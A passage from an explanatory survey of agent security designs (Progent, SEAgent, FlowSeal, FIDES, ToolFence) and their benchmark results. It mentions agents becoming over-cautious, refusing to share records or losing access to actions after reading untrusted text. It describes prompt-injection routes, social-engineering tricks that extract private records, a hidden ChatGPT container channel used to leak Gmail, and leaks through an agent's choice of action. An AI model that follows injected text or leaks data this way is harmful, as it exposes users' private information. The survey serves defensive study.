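A related design, Prompt Flow Integrity, splits an agent into trusted and untrusted components to protect its sequence of actions, according to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026).

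### Progent: rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and inputs of every tool call against a list of rules instead of labeling data. A model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient.

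Before a rule change takes effect, a solver, a program that can compare sets of rules mathematically, checks whether the change would allow any new calls. Progent automatically applies changes that allow none, and the rest need approval. A hostile email may cause the model to propose a rule that allows sending mail to an outsider, but the rule has no effect until somebody approves it. This design guarantees that the agent's permitted actions never grow without approval, but it relies on the user's request and the approver being trustworthy.

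Without a defence, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. Progent lowered these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, while task completion stayed about the same. In these tests, every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, though a task can involve many updates.

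According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and covers tool calls but not attacks on the agent's text output. For a help desk, the larger gap is that Progent doesn't track where the text in a reply came from. A rule can restrict replies to the current ticket, but if it allows any text, a reply can still contain an integration token.

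### SEAgent: rules on paths between tools

SEAgent, published by Ji and colleagues in January 2026, is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules decide what each part of a system may do. It labels whole tools, agents and databases. While an agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tool's results reached which agent and what that agent called next, and checks each path against its rules.

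One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside text to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Another blocks any path from sensitive personal data to the email tool. The first rule would have stopped the support ticket from leaking tokens if reading tickets and posting replies had been separate tools. `execute_sql` would have a single label for everything it does, so the rule could also block the developer's harmless queries. The second rule names only the email tool, so a company would need to add its chat tool and every other tool that can send data out.

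SEAgent depends on correct labels and trustworthy tool makers. It is guaranteed to block any path that matches a "deny" rule, but it allows any action that matches no rule.

SEAgent cut attack success from 39.14% to 0% on AgentDojo, and attack success was also 0% on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool results. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules to match the kinds of attack they tested, so these scores mainly confirm that the mechanism works. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, SEAgent wrongly blocked no tasks that used one or two tools and 5.13% of those that used more. Both false alarms involved Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted in real use. That would end the false alarms but also reopen a route for attackers, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

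### Leaks without an injection

In their September 2026 study, Shim and colleagues looked at people who obtain private data from an agent through ordinary requests. The agent holds sensitive records, such as a man's mental health diagnosis, and an acquaintance without permission tries to learn them in one of three ways:

- The acquaintance shares a page and asks the agent to fill in its section, which looks like routine teamwork.
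- The acquaintance lists true and false records together and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves are the true ones.
- The acquaintance asks for a one-word reply by email, while a separate shared page asks for the details.

The researchers first tried these on an agent that ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and was instructed to check identities and ask for consent. It leaked 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items respectively. The model followed its consent procedure only when it recognised a request for information, and these didn't look like requests for information.

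The study's own defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every outgoing call and tracks which protected records the agent has read. If the destination isn't cleared, a separate model compares the proposed output with those records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". With FlowSeal, leakage fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion trick extracted 34.7% of items from an agent with an earlier defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

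FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of the other defences completed 75.9% but leaked 31.8% of items to the shared-page trick.

These results rely heavily on the separate model. When the researchers made its answer always "blocked", the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they made it always "safe", leakage from the shared-page trick rose to 24.9%. Ordinary software ensures that the check happens, but the model makes the decision. The study excludes prompt injection, so it doesn't show whether hostile text could mislead the model.

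Shim and colleagues also write that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the model and would be vulnerable to the same tricks. They did not test FIDES, and their description doesn't match Costa and colleagues' design, in which ordinary software applies the rules.

### An outlet nobody listed

The release rule works only for outlets that the software is set up to check. In September 2026, Check Point Research described a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, and containers from different accounts could not contact each other directly. But they could all reach an internal service for installing software, where one container could leave data for another to read.

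TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the attacker had to get a prompt or shared conversation to the victim. In the researchers' demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session during an ordinary reply. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that OpenAI has shut down the service involved.

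A label check on emails, web requests and replies would have missed this, because the data left through a service meant for delivering software. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had already described another hidden path, from ChatGPT's code environment to the public internet.

The safest default is to treat every route data can take as public until somebody has cleared it. Microsoft suggests treating links that an agent displays this way unless their host is on an approved list. In the September case, each account would have needed its own copy of the service, or a shared copy that containers could read but not write to. Blocking unknown network addresses would not have been enough, because the containers were supposed to reach the service.

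### Wrong and missing labels

Microsoft's agent framework, which now includes FIDES, treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who connects a help desk without labelling it gets no protection for that data. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more work until someone had labelled every tool.

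Software can guess some labels. Microsoft proposes marking a tool's results as untrusted if the tool reaches outside systems, and as private if it requires a sign-in. Someone should check these guesses, because help desk tickets might not be marked untrusted if they sit in an internal system, even though outsiders write them. Similarly, GitHub's MCP server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted a customer's message into one.

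### When the plan depends on the ticket

Support staff often have to read a ticket before they know what to do. According to Costa and colleagues, the necessary steps in about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks depend on what the agent reads. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a website that emails a login code and tells the agent where to enter it. An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not log in.

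FIDES can handle some of these tasks by limiting the quarantined model to a fixed list of options. The model might classify a ticket as a password problem, a billing question or a fault report, and trusted software would then start the matching procedure. An attacker could make the model choose the wrong option but could not add a new one.

ToolFence lets the agent request a permission that the original plan left out. An isolated model reviews the request, and ordinary software then checks each call's inputs, including where they came from. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from that bill, not another message. With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0% and lowered task completion by 2 percentage points. But the reviewing model can make mistakes, so letting the agent request more permissions weakens the guarantee.

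### False refusals and extra cost

In Microsoft's framework, once the model reads one untrusted item, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that item. A help desk agent could therefore lose access to most consequential actions after its first ticket. To avoid this, the framework hides untrusted text in variables by default, as in Costa and colleagues' design. It can also ask a person to approve a blocked call. This brings back the risk of approval fatigue, though the person sees only calls that broke a rule, along with the label that caused the block.

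FlowSeal was too cautious about sharing records. It shared them in 32.7% of cases where their owner would have agreed, compared with 61–86% for the other defences. Shim and colleagues found that FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often.

The overhead of these defenses varies widely. On a subset of tasks, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long to run as an unprotected agent, while their own ToolFence took 1.63 times as long. Their comparison may be biased because ToolFence competes with CaMeL, but a large slowdown is plausible because CaMeL runs two models and an interpreter. FlowSeal added about 18% to the cost of a run and 37% to its latency, partly because agents rewrote blocked messages and sent them again. SEAgent's rule checks took only a few milliseconds.

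### Leaks through the choice of action

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose it closes a ticket if a customer's account is under investigation and leaves the ticket open otherwise. The customer can then tell from the ticket's status whether the account is under investigation. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES blocks direct flows of data but not this kind of leak.

There is a limit to how much each choice can reveal. If an attacker can see which of *k* tools an agent uses at each of *n* steps, then:

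information leaked ≤ *n* × log₂ *k* bits

With four tools, each step reveals at most two bits, so stealing a random 128-bit key would take at least 64 steps. A cap on the number of steps would make this impractical, but it would not protect a one-bit secret, such as whether a diagnosis is real, which the deletion trick in Shim and colleagues' study reveals.

Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would also stop these leaks, but rejected it because it would let the agent take almost no visible action after reading anything secret. Rejecting it seems reasonable for most office work. For a few very sensitive records, a company could still apply the stricter rule and have a person handle whatever the agent cannot do.

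### Designs in use

FIDES is the furthest along. Microsoft released it as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026. Developers can also switch on labels in GitHub's MCP server and an experimental version of the rules in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant. The Copilot version covers only some of GitHub's tools and no other MCP servers.

CaMeL, Progent and SEAgent are research systems. Progent may be the easiest to add to an existing agent, because it sits between the agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues tested it with LangChain, with OpenAI's software kit for agents, and with the coding agent OpenHands, and around 1% of attacks succeeded in each case.

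For other services, Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that adds labels and rules to existing MCP servers. One sample rule covers messages to a Teams channel. If untrusted text has influenced the agent, the gateway looks up the channel's current members and asks the user before sending anything that some of them aren't allowed to read. To apply the same check to ticket replies, a company would have to describe each help desk tool's output, write a function that labels it, and write or choose a rule for each tool.
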